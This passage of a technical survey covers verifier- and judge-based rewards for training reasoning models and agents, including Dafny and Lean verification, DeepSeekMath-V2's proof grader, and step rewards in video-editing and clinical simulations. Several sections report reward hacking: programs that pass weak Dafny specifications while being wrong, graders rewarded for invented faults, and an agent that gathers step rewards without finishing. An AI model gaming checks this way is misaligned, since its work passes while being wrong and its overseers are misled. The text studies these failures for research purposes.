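Self-distillation has also proved unstable on long mathematical reasoning, where the extra information is usually a correct solution. In *Rebellious Student* (2026), the score of Qwen3-8B-Base fell to 0 within 20 training steps. *STEPS* (2026) tried more than 12 configurations and reports declining validation results and shorter responses. Hübotter and colleagues had presented shorter responses as a benefit, but *Rebellious Student* attributes the instability to the loss of words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often accompany rechecking. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) proposes using GRPO for correct attempts and SDPO for failed ones.

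### Verified programs with weak specifications

A program verifier, unlike a test suite, tries to prove a program correct for all inputs. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, requires a specification that states which inputs are permitted and what must be true of the result. The MIT thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (May 2026) used Dafny's results as rewards for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model received 1 for a verified program and 0.1 for one that compiled but failed verification. Its average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

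Much of that gain came from weak specifications. In one problem, about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the result not be negative, so the model wrote a program that returned 0, which was verified despite being wrong. In another, about the area of a farm, the specification included a function that calculated the answer, so the model called it. That program is correct, but rewarding it teaches the model little about programming. The reward function already rejected programs that changed the specification or switched off verification, but programs like these pass without doing either.

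A language model then rated all 2,334 Dafny problems in a larger benchmark, and the researcher kept 1,149 that seemed faithful to the original task and not too easy. On these, the 7-billion-parameter model's average reward peaked at 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end of training.

The next experiment returned Dafny's messages to the model and allowed four attempts. A program verified on the first attempt earned a reward of 1, and each extra attempt multiplied it by 0.75. The final model produced a verified program for 31.1% of held-out problems.

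The thesis presents this as an improvement from 9.7% to 31.1%, but the figures aren't comparable. The 9.7% is the smaller model's average reward for a single attempt, including partial credit, at the end of a run that had deteriorated. The 31.1% is the success rate of a 30-billion-parameter model with four attempts. At each model's best checkpoint, the figures were 24.7% and 32.5%.

The model also hardly learned to repair programs. Of 90 successful conversations in the validation logs, 87 succeeded on the first attempt. Only 3 of the 233 conversations that began with a failure ended in a verified program. In more than half of the training conversations that began with a failure, the model later fell into making empty or almost empty edits. Successful repairs were probably too rare for the model to learn from them through reinforcement learning, and the discount gave them a smaller reward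 than first-attempt successes.

### The same messages without training

*VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean's messages to guide a search and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The model first writes five proofs of a theorem. If Lean rejects them all, the program keeps the valid steps before each error and records what remained to be proved. It also tries to replace the failing step with one of Lean's automatic tactics. The model then sees the rejected attempts and their error messages, and writes six new ways to finish the proof from one of the saved positions. This can happen up to ten times.

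The table shows how many of 244 MiniF2F theorems two inexpensive general-purpose models proved.

| Version | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Five proofs, no search | 175 | 149 |
| One round of search | 204 | 189 |
| Full search, rejected attempts and messages hidden from the model | 208 | 197 |
| Full search | 212 | 202 |

Hiding the failed attempts and error messages from the model reduced the number of theorems proved by only four or five, but the program was still using Lean's output to save partial proofs and repair steps. Before the model wrote anything new, the program reprocessed the first five attempts and recovered near misses that a pass-or-fail check would have discarded. This produced 10 of Haiku's 37 additional proofs and 17 of Luna's 53.

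The search roughly doubled the cost of using Haiku, from $0.67 to $1.44 for the whole test set, so the comparison with five samples is not at equal cost. But extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the gain. The researchers also tested a method that wrote proof outlines and filled the gaps automatically, without showing the model any of Lean's output. That method cost $1.87 on top of the initial samples and proved only two more theorems.

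VERITAS doesn't change the model's parameters, so it has to search again for every new theorem. Training takes a lot of computation, but the model can reuse what it learns. The 70-billion-parameter RLEF run took about 20 hours on 2,304 processors, with more than half of them generating programs rather than training the model.

### When checking is slow

The first Dafny experiment made about 200,000 calls to the verifier. If each call took 10 seconds, running them one after another would take 23 days, so training needs many verifiers running in parallel. A time limit keeps slow calls from delaying the rest, but it can also reject a correct program that the verifier didn't finish checking.

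Loading the mathematical library can take up much of Lean's running time. VERITAS reduces this time by putting all the candidates from one round in a single file, so Lean loads the library only once. It also asks the model to estimate which theorems are worth a full search. Without this estimate, the search with Haiku cost 41% more and proved one more theorem, while the search with Luna cost 26% more and proved five more.

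A more elaborate search can also waste computation. The second half of the MIT thesis uses an untrained system that splits Lean problems into smaller goals, inspects the remaining goals and repairs failed proofs. On 26 program-verification tasks, this system solved 18 with 3,231 model calls, while simple repair solved 12 with 159 calls. On 30 harder tasks from a cryptography library, it solved two with 2,084 calls, while simple repair solved three with 142.

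## A language model that grades whole proofs: DeepSeekMath-V2

Lean checks only proofs written in its own language, and most mathematicians write in ordinary prose. An answer key can't check prose proofs either, because a bad proof can end with the same line as a good one. Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of the first n odd numbers is n². A model notes that 1 = 1², 1 + 3 = 2² and 1 + 3 + 5 = 3², then declares that the formula holds for every n. Its last line is the statement the problem asked for, but checking three cases doesn't prove the formula for the rest.

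In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek trained a language model to grade proofs written in prose, then used its grades to train a model to write proofs. They had found that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and often approved proofs with obvious flaws.

### From expert grades to a trained verifier

The team collected 17,503 problems from online archives of mathematics contests. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs, revising them over several rounds because its first drafts were short and full of errors. Mathematicians then graded a random sample:

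- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof with every step justified;
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details;
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a severe gap.

A proof that cites a published result without proving it can't get a 1.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It writes an analysis that lists any faults and then gives a grade. The team trained it with GRPO, using the reward

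R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where s is the expert's grade and s′ is the verifier's. R_format is 1 if the response has both an analysis and a grade in the required form, and 0 otherwise. The odd-number "proof" deserves a 0, so a verifier that grades it 0, 0.5 or 1 earns 1, 0.5 or 0.

This reward doesn't depend on the faults the verifier lists. The verifier could claim that 1 + 3 + 5 isn't 9, grade the proof 0 for that reason and receive the full reward. The problem of right answers from wrong steps can therefore also occur in the verifier's own reasoning.

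### Checking the criticisms

DeepSeek's remedy was meta-verification, which checks whether the faults an analysis alleges are real and whether they justify the grade it gives the proof. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. An analysis gets 1 if all the faults it alleges are real, 0.5 if only some are, and 0 if none are. It also gets 0.5 if all the faults are real but it misstates something or gives a grade that doesn't fit them.

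The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. For the odd-number proof, the possible rewards include these:

| Verifier's analysis | Grade given | Closeness to expert grade | Meta-verifier's grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No argument for general n | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same fault, plus an invented one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only an invented fault | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
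| No faults | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row follows from the meta-verifier's instructions, which require it to accept an analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors. It therefore catches reports of nonexistent errors but not missed errors, which only the expert's grade penalises.

On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average score for the quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's grades stayed as accurate as before. However, the verifier had just been trained to raise the meta-verifier's score, so the increase doesn't establish whether experts would also have found fewer invented faults.

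*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the loophole is real. Experts with doctoral-level training located the errors in 888 model-written proofs of university mathematics, and the team then tested 11 models as graders. When a rejection counted only if its reasons matched the experts' analysis, the average share of flawed proofs correctly rejected fell by 12.3 percentage points. The team also trained a 35-billion-parameter grader in two ways. Rewarding only the verdict raised the share of flawed proofs it rejected from 51.6% to 67.3%, and rewarding the reasons as well raised it to 72.1%. The test had only 94 proofs, so the two versions differed by fewer than five proofs.

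### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

The proof writer, or generator, started from the trained verifier's parameters and learned from the verifier's grades. If a proof failed, the generator could often fix it when given the verifier's criticisms. But when asked to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found errors.

The team therefore made the self-assessment part of the task. The generator writes a proof and then an analysis of it in the verifier's format. If the response has the right format, the reward is

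0.76 × (proof's grade) + 0.24 × (closeness of the self-assigned grade) × (quality of the self-analysis)

The verifier supplies the proof's grade, the closeness is again 1 minus the difference between the two grades, and meta-verification supplies the quality.

| Verifier's grade for the proof | Generator's self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, no faults | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.00 |
| 1 | 0, with invented faults | 0.76 + 0 = 0.76 |
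| 0.5 | 0.5, with the real fault | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1, no faults | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
| 0 | 0, with the real faults | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| 0 | 1, no faults | 0 |

When a proof fails, the generator receives a reward of 0.24 if it assesses the proof accurately and 0 if it calls the proof correct. This provides a training signal on problems that are too hard for the generator, where a reward for the proof alone would provide none. For example, if all four attempts in a group fail and two are accurately assessed, the rewards are 0.24, 0.24, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The reward also encourages the generator to look for faults before it finishes, because a repaired proof receives a much higher reward than an accurately assessed failure.

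"Correct" in this table means only that the verifier graded the proof 1. If the verifier misses an error in a proof and the generator also reports no faults, the proof still receives the full reward of 1.00. The reward for self-assessment trains the generator to match the verifier's grades, including where those grades are wrong.

### Replacing the expert graders

Policies trained against fixed step verifiers have learned to exploit them with padding and empty answers. DeepSeek instead improved the verifier in each round, trained the proof generator against it, and then used the new generator's proofs to help train the next verifier. When DeepSeek rejected process reward models (PRMs) for DeepSeek-R1, it had counted the need to retrain them as a drawback.

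The new proofs needed grades, and experts took longer as the problems got harder and the errors subtler. At first the verifier wrote several analyses of each proof to point the experts to possible faults. The team then noticed that reviewing alleged faults is the meta-verifier's job, and automated the whole procedure:

1. The verifier analyses the proof several times.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the model runs several meta-verifications. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
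3. If enough valid analyses give the lowest grade that any analysis gave, that grade becomes the label.
4. If no analysis reports a fault that survives review, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Suppose five of eight analyses find no issues, one scores the proof 0.5 and two score it 0. If two confirmed analyses are required and the meta-verifications confirm both zeros, the label is 0, even though most analyses found no issues. If the meta-verifications reject all three criticisms, the label is 1.

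This procedure replaced human grading entirely in the last two rounds. In earlier rounds, people graded both proofs and analyses. DeepSeek reports that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments but gives no rate of agreement.

### Searching with 64 proofs and 64 checks

For the hardest problems, the final generator also verified its own proofs. The search began with 64 proofs of a problem and 64 analyses of each. In every round it kept the 64 proofs with the highest average grades and paired each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that reported faults. The model then wrote a revised proof for each of the 512 pairs. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

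Requiring 64 approvals makes sense if a single check often misses a fault by chance. If each check has a 10% chance of finding a fault, the probability that at least one of 64 independent checks finds it is 99.9%. If each check has a 1% chance, that probability falls to 47%. More checks don't help if the model can't detect the fault at all.

Experts graded the best proof from each search, but DeepSeek's own verifier judged some of the other results.

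| Test | Result | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | experts |
| Putnam 2024 (US undergraduates) | 118 of 120 points; best human score 90 | experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 30 basic problems | 99.0% | experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 30 advanced problems | 61.9% | experts |
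| 91 problems at the level of China's national school league | ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | own verifier |
| IMO shortlist 2024, up to eight successive attempts | grades rose with more attempts | own verifier |

The two percentages come from The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*, which also reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 65.7% on the advanced problems. DeepSeek's experts graded only their own model and took the other scores from the benchmark's creators, so a gap of a few points may partly reflect different graders.

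The lead over GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is weak evidence, because DeepSeek's generator was trained to satisfy this kind of verifier and the other two models weren't. The expert grades are much more convincing. If the generator had mainly learned to exploit the verifier, the experts would have rejected its highest-scoring proofs. Shao and colleagues report that the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that on the others the generator usually identified the real faults in its own proof. However, the three contests contain only 24 problems.

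### One grade for the whole proof

The verifier reads every step, and a bad step can lower the grade even if the conclusion is true. In that respect it does what process supervision is meant to do. But it gives the whole proof a single grade, which GRPO applies to every token, so training still penalizes the good steps in a failed proof along with the bad ones.

So DeepSeekMath-V2 judges the reasoning but assigns credit as outcome supervision does. The location of an error does matter during the search, because the generator reads the verifier's criticisms before revising. It uses them like error messages from a compiler or from Lean.

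In training, the verifier also gets one reward for a long analysis, as in TIPS, where the reward depended only on the verdict. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a proof verifier on step labels. A Claude model that could not see Lean's output wrote proofs that paired every sentence with a Lean step. Lean then checked the formal steps. Sentences before the first failure were labelled "correct", and the failing sentence and all later ones were labelled "incorrect". Filtering out failures that concerned only the formal code left 152,005 labelled steps in 10,634 proofs.

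For a flawed proof, 70% of the verifier's reward was the share of correct steps it recognised multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it recognised. The other 30% was for a correct overall verdict. If the last two of six steps are wrong and the verifier rejects the proof but flags only the sixth step, it gets 0.7 × (1 × 0.5) + 0.3 = 0.65. If it instead approves every step and the whole proof, it gets 0.

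A verifier with 4 billion parameters labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of 200 held-out proofs, compared with 60.3% after the same training on PRM800K and 48.2% before training. It also did better on two outside tests of competition proofs, but worse on ProcessBench (74.9 against 83.0), whose solutions resemble those in PRM800K. The comparison is between two sets of step labels, so it doesn't show whether step labels train a better proof verifier than single grades. The Lean labels are also noisy. Another Claude model judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound in each of the two largest error classes.

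### ProofVerifier and the flaws that get through

DeepSeek's plan depends on the verifier staying ahead of the generator it trains, and later graders give some idea of how hard that is. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) describes models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained to judge proofs as correct or incorrect. The labels came mostly from three language models that judged each proof five times in total. The team kept a proof only if all five judgments agreed, and had people check samples from each combination of problem source, prompt and proof-writing model. The team rejected 12 of the 30 combinations it audited. In the other 18, the labels agreed with the human checks 94.3% of the time on average.

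Training rewarded only the correct verdict, and it was unstable. Early on, the models tended to approve proofs in short responses, while rejections took long explanations. Plain GRPO gives every response the same total weight, so each token of a 100-token approval counts nine times as much as a token of a 900-token rejection. With this weighting, the reasoning shrank to almost nothing. When every token had the same weight instead, responses became long and repetitive. A mixture of 60% of the first weighting and 40% of the second worked. In the example, it gives the approval 34% of the total weight and the rejection 66%.

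The second problem resembled DeepSeek's loophole. Some responses rambled or kept repeating the instructions but still earned the reward because they ended with the right verdict. In the collapses the researchers inspected, output often degenerated within five to ten updates after such text appeared. They added a language model that cancelled the reward for incoherent responses. This is much cruder than meta-verification because it doesn't check whether the criticisms are true.

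On 238 proofs graded by people, the largest model reached 82.4% accuracy, up from 72.5% before training. Approving every proof would have scored 59%. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 76.8%, but it rejected only 56% to 62% of the flawed proofs, depending on the type of error. These figures imply that it accepted about 43% of flawed proofs and rejected about 10% of sound ones. By the rule for random errors, a reward from this verifier would keep a little under half its signal, even before a generator learned which errors the verifier misses. Yang and colleagues used their verifier only to choose among finished proofs and did not train a generator against it.

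Stronger graders make fewer errors, but they still accept many flawed proofs. Kong and colleagues improved their grader with more expert labels and repaired proofs, then ran it eight times on every proof and accepted only those that passed every time. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe OSVerify, a system that divides a proof into smaller and smaller parts, proposes possible errors in each, and then has a model judge every proposed error separately. They set the threshold for rejecting a proof so that the system rejected at most 5% of sound proofs.

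| Grader | Proofs | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofVerifier, 8 billion parameters | competition | 43% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | university | 62% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort), prompted | university | 27% | 21% |
| Kong and colleagues' grader, one pass | university | 23% | 19% |
| Kong and colleagues' grader, eight passes | university | 15% | 21% |
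| OSVerify, trained version | research | 38% | at most 5% |

The proofs differ in difficulty, so the rows aren't a ranking. Nie and colleagues also chose a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate problems too hard for a verifier to judge. By October 2026 the best general models were more accurate. In Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' tests on IMO-level proofs, four models from Anthropic and OpenAI, none specially trained for the task, averaged 81% to 85% across sound and flawed proofs.

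Grading a proof is harder without a reference solution, and DeepSeek's grader works without one. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted subtle errors in 48 solutions to US Olympiad problems and compared grades from 0 to 7. On a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is identical grades, two experts scored 0.76. The best model reached only 0.53 without a reference solution, and no model reached 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme.

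### Whether the verifier can stay ahead

The plan assumes that confirming an alleged fault is easier than searching for one. Nie and colleagues tested this on research-level proofs. They measured how often a model gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one, where guessing would score 0.5. The same model scored 0.68 when judging whole proofs and 0.90 when judging single alleged errors. This supports DeepSeek's use of meta-verification to review criticisms, but a model still has to propose the right criticism first.

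Repeating a check helps only up to a point. Kong and colleagues' grader accepted 23% of flawed proofs in one pass. If its misses were independent and equally likely for every proof, it would have accepted fewer than 0.001% in all eight passes, but it accepted 15%. The grader was evidently missing the same flaws each time. Nie and colleagues likewise found that the benefit of repeated votes levelled off.

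This matters most for DeepSeek's automatic labels. A proof gets a 1 when repeated analysis finds no fault that survives review, so a proof whose only flaw is one the verifier can never detect becomes a training example of a correct proof. Retraining on such labels can make the verifier more reliable at finding faults it already finds sometimes, but it can't correct a consistent blind spot and may reinforce it. DeepSeek's contest results show that the verifier was good enough to train a very strong generator, but not whether the verifier's lead over the generator grew or shrank from round to round. Measuring that would require experts to grade a sample of accepted proofs after each round.

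A generator can also improve while its verifier stays the same. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) first trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. They then used reinforcement learning with a fixed grader, gpt-oss-20b, which had a detailed marking scheme for every problem. Scores on two separate proof benchmarks rose along with the training reward. The marking schemes probably account for much of the grader's reliability, but writing them required reference solutions, which open problems don't have.

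The results on open problems are mixed. In *LemmaBench* (2026), experts reviewed research-level proofs that a language model had accepted in 2025 and found 67% to 83% of them correct. In *QED* (2026), which describes a proof-writing system unrelated to QED-Nano, a verifier based on GPT-5.5 accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed that all 17 were correct. With so few acceptances, the true share of wrong proofs among those the verifier accepts could still be as high as 16%. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI and in every one found mistakes that the company's internal models had overlooked.

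## Step rewards for agents that use tools

An agent is a language model that uses tools, for example to search a database, edit a file or ask a patient a question. It reads each result and chooses what to do next. These actions are harder to judge than lines of mathematics. In the ticket problem, 4 × 7 = 26 is wrong whatever comes after it. But a search that finds nothing may be useful if it leads the agent to a better query, and a good question is wasted if the agent ignores the answer. Many different sequences of actions are usually acceptable, so a judge can't mark an action wrong just because a reference solution doesn't contain it.

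Attempts are also longer, which strengthens the case for feedback on single steps but gives the agent more chances to collect step rewards without finishing the task.

### Editing a film trailer

In October 2026, *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* compared the two kinds of reward on video editing. The researchers built 797 tasks from 49 films and their released trailers, and kept the tasks from six of the films for testing. Each task covers a short stretch of a trailer and asks the agent to do one of four jobs:

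- choose the right shots from a pool of 21 to 36;
- put shuffled shots in order;
- trim each shot;
- add dialogue, music and transitions to a finished sequence of shots and render the video (the "Fine Cut").

The agent can look at frames, measure the sound, and cut and join files. A turn is one response from the model and can include several tool calls. Before training, the agent averaged 15 to 22 turns on the first three jobs and 87 on a Fine Cut, with a limit of 100.

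A program scores the choice and order of shots against the real trailer. The program and a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, both score the trimming. Gemini alone grades the Fine Cut, and most of that grade depends on whether the edit works, not on how closely it follows the trailer.

A different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judges the turns. It reads ten at a time, with the tools' output, and gives each turn one of these scores:

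- +1 for new and relevant information, a verified correction or an edit that advances the task;
- 0 for routine work;
- −1 for an error, a false claim to have checked something, or pointless repetition.

It can also abstain. It judges every turn three times, and the average becomes the turn's process reward. The advantage of each token in a turn is then

A = A_outcome + λ × A_turn

where A_outcome is the usual GRPO advantage for the whole attempt and λ is the weight of the step reward. A_turn compares the turn's score with the scores of the same-numbered turn in other attempts at the task. Suppose an attempt has an outcome advantage of −0.5, and its twelfth turn scores one standard deviation above the other twelfth turns. With λ = 0.5, the total for that turn is −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0, so training no longer discourages it.

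The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, for 50 updates with each method. Scores run from 0 to 1. The last column gives the share of attempts that hit a limit on turns or text before the agent finished.

| Training | Choosing | Ordering | Trimming | Fine Cut | All tasks | Hit a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
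| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Step reward, fixed weight | 0.482 | 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Step reward, weight reduced to zero | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

### Gathering evidence without finishing

With a fixed weight of 0.5, the process reward rose throughout training, but the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent kept calling tools to collect evidence and often ran out of turns before it submitted anything. It averaged 82 turns and 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 45 turns and 52 calls after outcome-only training. When choosing shots, it took twice as many turns as the outcome-only agent and scored 0.482, while selecting every shot would have scored 0.478.

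The judge's rules help explain this. Looking at new footage could earn +1, while a routine file operation or status report earned 0, so another inspection could score better than handing in the work. The rule against repetition applied only when the agent ran the same command three turns in a row and got the same output. Each extra step could look good by itself, as with padding in written solutions.

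The researchers then tried removing the step reward partway through. They took the model from update 20 of the fixed-weight run and continued training with the weight

λ = 0.5 × (1 − (u − 20)/10)³

where u is the number of the update. The weight was 0.36 at update 21, 0.06 at update 25 and zero from update 30 on, so the last 20 updates used only the outcome reward.

The agent still looked at more images per attempt than it did after outcome-only training (130 against 84), but now it usually finished. Its Fine Cut score was 45% higher than the outcome-only agent's (0.293 against 0.201). Their average scores on the other three jobs were nearly equal (0.568 and 0.559).

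These figures come from one training run per method, and the test set had only 26 Fine Cut tasks. The researchers also chose the period for reducing the weight after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong. The fall in unfinished attempts from 44.1% to 6.2% is too large to dismiss as noise, but the size of the gain over outcome-only training is much less certain.

Even more detailed feedback, given on every token, did worse. In a form of self-distillation, the agent learned to match a copy of itself that had seen extra information. When that information was the reference answer, the overall score hardly changed (0.277). When the copy instead saw advice from Gemini 3.8 Flash on each turn, the score fell to 0.044, and the agent gave up after about 12 turns.

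### ProVer: testing what the judge proposes

Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, don't let the judge set the reward at all. In their method, ProVer, the judge only suggests where to look:

1. The agent makes eight attempts at a task. If one, two or three succeed, the method takes the shortest success.
2. A judge, the small OpenAI model GPT-5.4 mini, compares this attempt with the failures and picks out up to four consecutive turns that seem to have made the difference.
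3. A program restores the environment to its state just before those turns, and the agent tries to finish from there eight times. It does the same from the state just after them.
4. If the agent succeeds more often from the later state, the method adds the difference in success rates to the advantage of every token in those turns.

Suppose two of the eight original attempts succeed. ProVer's version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the agent finishes 2 times out of 8 from the earlier state and 6 times out of 8 from the later one, the success rate rises by 0.5. The selected turns then get 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, and the rest of the attempt stays at 0.75.

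The team tested ProVer on household tasks in a text simulator, purchases in a simulated online shop and questions that require searching Wikipedia. The table shows the average percentage of successes across the three kinds of task for Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters.

| Training | 2 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with extra attempts to match ProVer's | 53.6 | 59.8 |
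| GRPO plus the judge's own scores for actions | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| ProVer | 59.4 | 64.4 |

ProVer beats GRPO by 5.4 and 4.3 points, or 9.91% and 7.12% in relative terms. The second row shows that extra attempts alone don't explain these gains. The third row used the same judge model, so testing the judge's opinion seems to work better than using it directly as the reward. However, the paper's error ranges come from repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs.

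The judge's suggestions mattered. When the team picked turns at random and tested them in the same way, the larger model scored 42.8% on the search questions, against ProVer's 47.0%. In the shop it scored 42.4%, below plain GRPO's 45.7%. Using GPT-5.4 as the judge produced weaker agents on all three tasks than using the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

Singh and colleagues had found that continuations could use up most of a training budget. ProVer samples them at only two points in one attempt, and only for groups with few successes. With the larger model, this increased the number of generated tokens by 2.4% on the household tasks, 11.6% in the shop and 16.8% on the search questions. The judge cost about 4 to 11 dollars for a run of 100 updates. Each update took 10% longer on the household tasks and 62% longer on the search questions. The comparison with extra attempts didn't adjust for this added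 time.

ProVer makes a rough estimate of each success rate from eight continuations and gives a bonus only when the estimate rises. If the agent succeeds half the time both before and after some useless turns, the estimate will still rise 40% of the time, and the average bonus will be about 0.10. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this bias. The method also has to restore the environment exactly, which is possible in a simulator but not on a live website or with a real patient.

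### Questions to a simulated patient

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, November 2026) studies an agent that has to decide when to stop asking questions. The main task simulates a patient with chest or abdominal pain. The agent can ask about any of 18 findings, and the simulator answers whether each is present. The agent then commits to one of five actions, such as emergency treatment. The reward is the value of that action for the patient's true condition, minus 0.03 for every question, so an action with a value of 0.90 taken after three questions gets a reward of 0.81.

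Because the researchers wrote the simulator, they could calculate the best possible strategy, which asks 3.9 questions on average. MedGemma-4B, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, asked an average of 2.5 before training and only 1.8 after outcome-only GRPO. Its average reward still rose, partly because it asked fewer questions.

The dense version added a credit for information during training:

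training reward = value of the action − 0.03 × questions + λ × reduction in uncertainty

Uncertainty here is the entropy of the possible conditions, given the findings so far. The simulator's probabilities determine it, so the credit needs no judge model. A repeated question gets no credit, and the total reduction can't exceed the initial uncertainty, however many questions the agent asks. GRPO still gave each dialogue a single score, so the credit changed which dialogues training favoured but didn't reinforce useful questions more than others in the same dialogue.

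The researchers left the information credit out of the evaluation. Otherwise, an agent could have appeared to improve by collecting the credit without making better decisions. The table shows results on 60 new cases, with averages and standard deviations over three training runs for the two trained versions.

| | Before training | Outcome only | With information credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.251 | 0.285 ± 0.027 | 0.313 ± 0.024 |
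| Moderate cases with a near-optimal dialogue | 26% | 38% ± 18 | 67% ± 10 |
| Questions per case | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The gain in average reward is modest, and the ranges overlap. The improvement on the 35 cases of moderate severity is clearer, but that measure is easy to meet, because a case counts if just one of 12 sampled dialogues comes within 0.03 of the best strategy's reward. Only two of the 60 cases were emergencies, far too few to show whether the agent became safer. Even with the credit, the agent asked roughly half as many questions as the best strategy.

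In a second task, choosing a dose of a blood thinner, much depends on λ. A useful question reduces uncertainty by about 0.33 units, so its credit is about 0.33 × λ. The best strategy uses an average of 2.8 questions.

| λ | Credit for a useful question | Questions asked | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.4 | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.2 | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 2.7 | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | 0.066 | 4.1 | −0.091 |

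At λ = 0.1 the credit just offsets the penalty for asking a question, and the agent asked about as many questions as the best strategy. But its average reward was lower than with no credit. Asking the right number of questions evidently didn't ensure that it asked the right ones or used the answers well. The researchers did only one training run at each setting.

They also tried training the agent on the pain cases in separate phases for gathering information and for deciding. By the end, it asked 5.0 questions per case. At one point during training, the share of harmless cases with a near-optimal dialogue had fallen from 48% to 4%, because the agent kept investigating patients who needed no further questions.

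### Making steps checkable

Information credit works without a judge only because the simulator's probabilities are known. For most tools, a checker needs other evidence, and one way to get it is to require the agent to show what each step is based on.

*PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) labels the steps of agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Its judge must mark a claim as bad if the retrieved documents don't support it, even if the claim is true. A search is good if it is specific and finds relevant documents, or if it tries a new approach after a failure. Unlike most labels for mathematics, these labels continue past the first mistake, because the agent can recover with a better query.

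A language model with 32 billion parameters labelled about 110,000 steps by these rules, and a smaller model, the judge, learned to write a reason and a verdict for each step. The team then explored alternative next steps for each question. They scored each step by the quality of the answers it led to, adding 0.3 if the judge approved it, and ranked the steps by score. The team used the resulting 15,877 preference pairs to train a 7-billion-parameter agent with DPO.

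Averaged over five sets of questions, the agent's answer exactly matched the reference 34.5% of the time. Without the step judge, the same procedure reached 32.7%, 1.8 points lower. Search-R1, an agent trained on final answers with over 30 times as many questions, reached 32.0%. The weight again affected accuracy. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered accuracy to 31.4%, below the version with no judge, although a weight of 1 gave 33.4%.

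The judge's labels were most reliable where there was something definite to check. When Claude Opus 4.7 relabelled a sample by the same rules, its agreement with the judge (Cohen's kappa) was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for steps of pure reasoning. The PRM that Zhang and colleagues built for mathematics was little help. It got worse at choosing among finished attempts as the number of attempts grew, probably because it doesn't check claims against documents.

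In May 2026, Kim, Wang and colleagues replaced the judge with a program in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*. They call the method verifiable process supervision and tested it on chess and arithmetic, not on tool use. For chess, the model first learns to imitate 10,000 generated analyses in a fixed format. Each analysis considers three moves and uses set phrases to state what each move captures, how play might continue and how likely the player is to win. During reinforcement learning, a program extracts these claims and compares them with a chess engine's analysis. The reward combines the quality of the chosen move with the accuracy of the claims, and gives more weight to the kinds of claim that the model still gets wrong.

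| Task and model | Reward | Right answers | Soundness of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Llama (8 billion) | outcome only | 54.1% | 31.2% |
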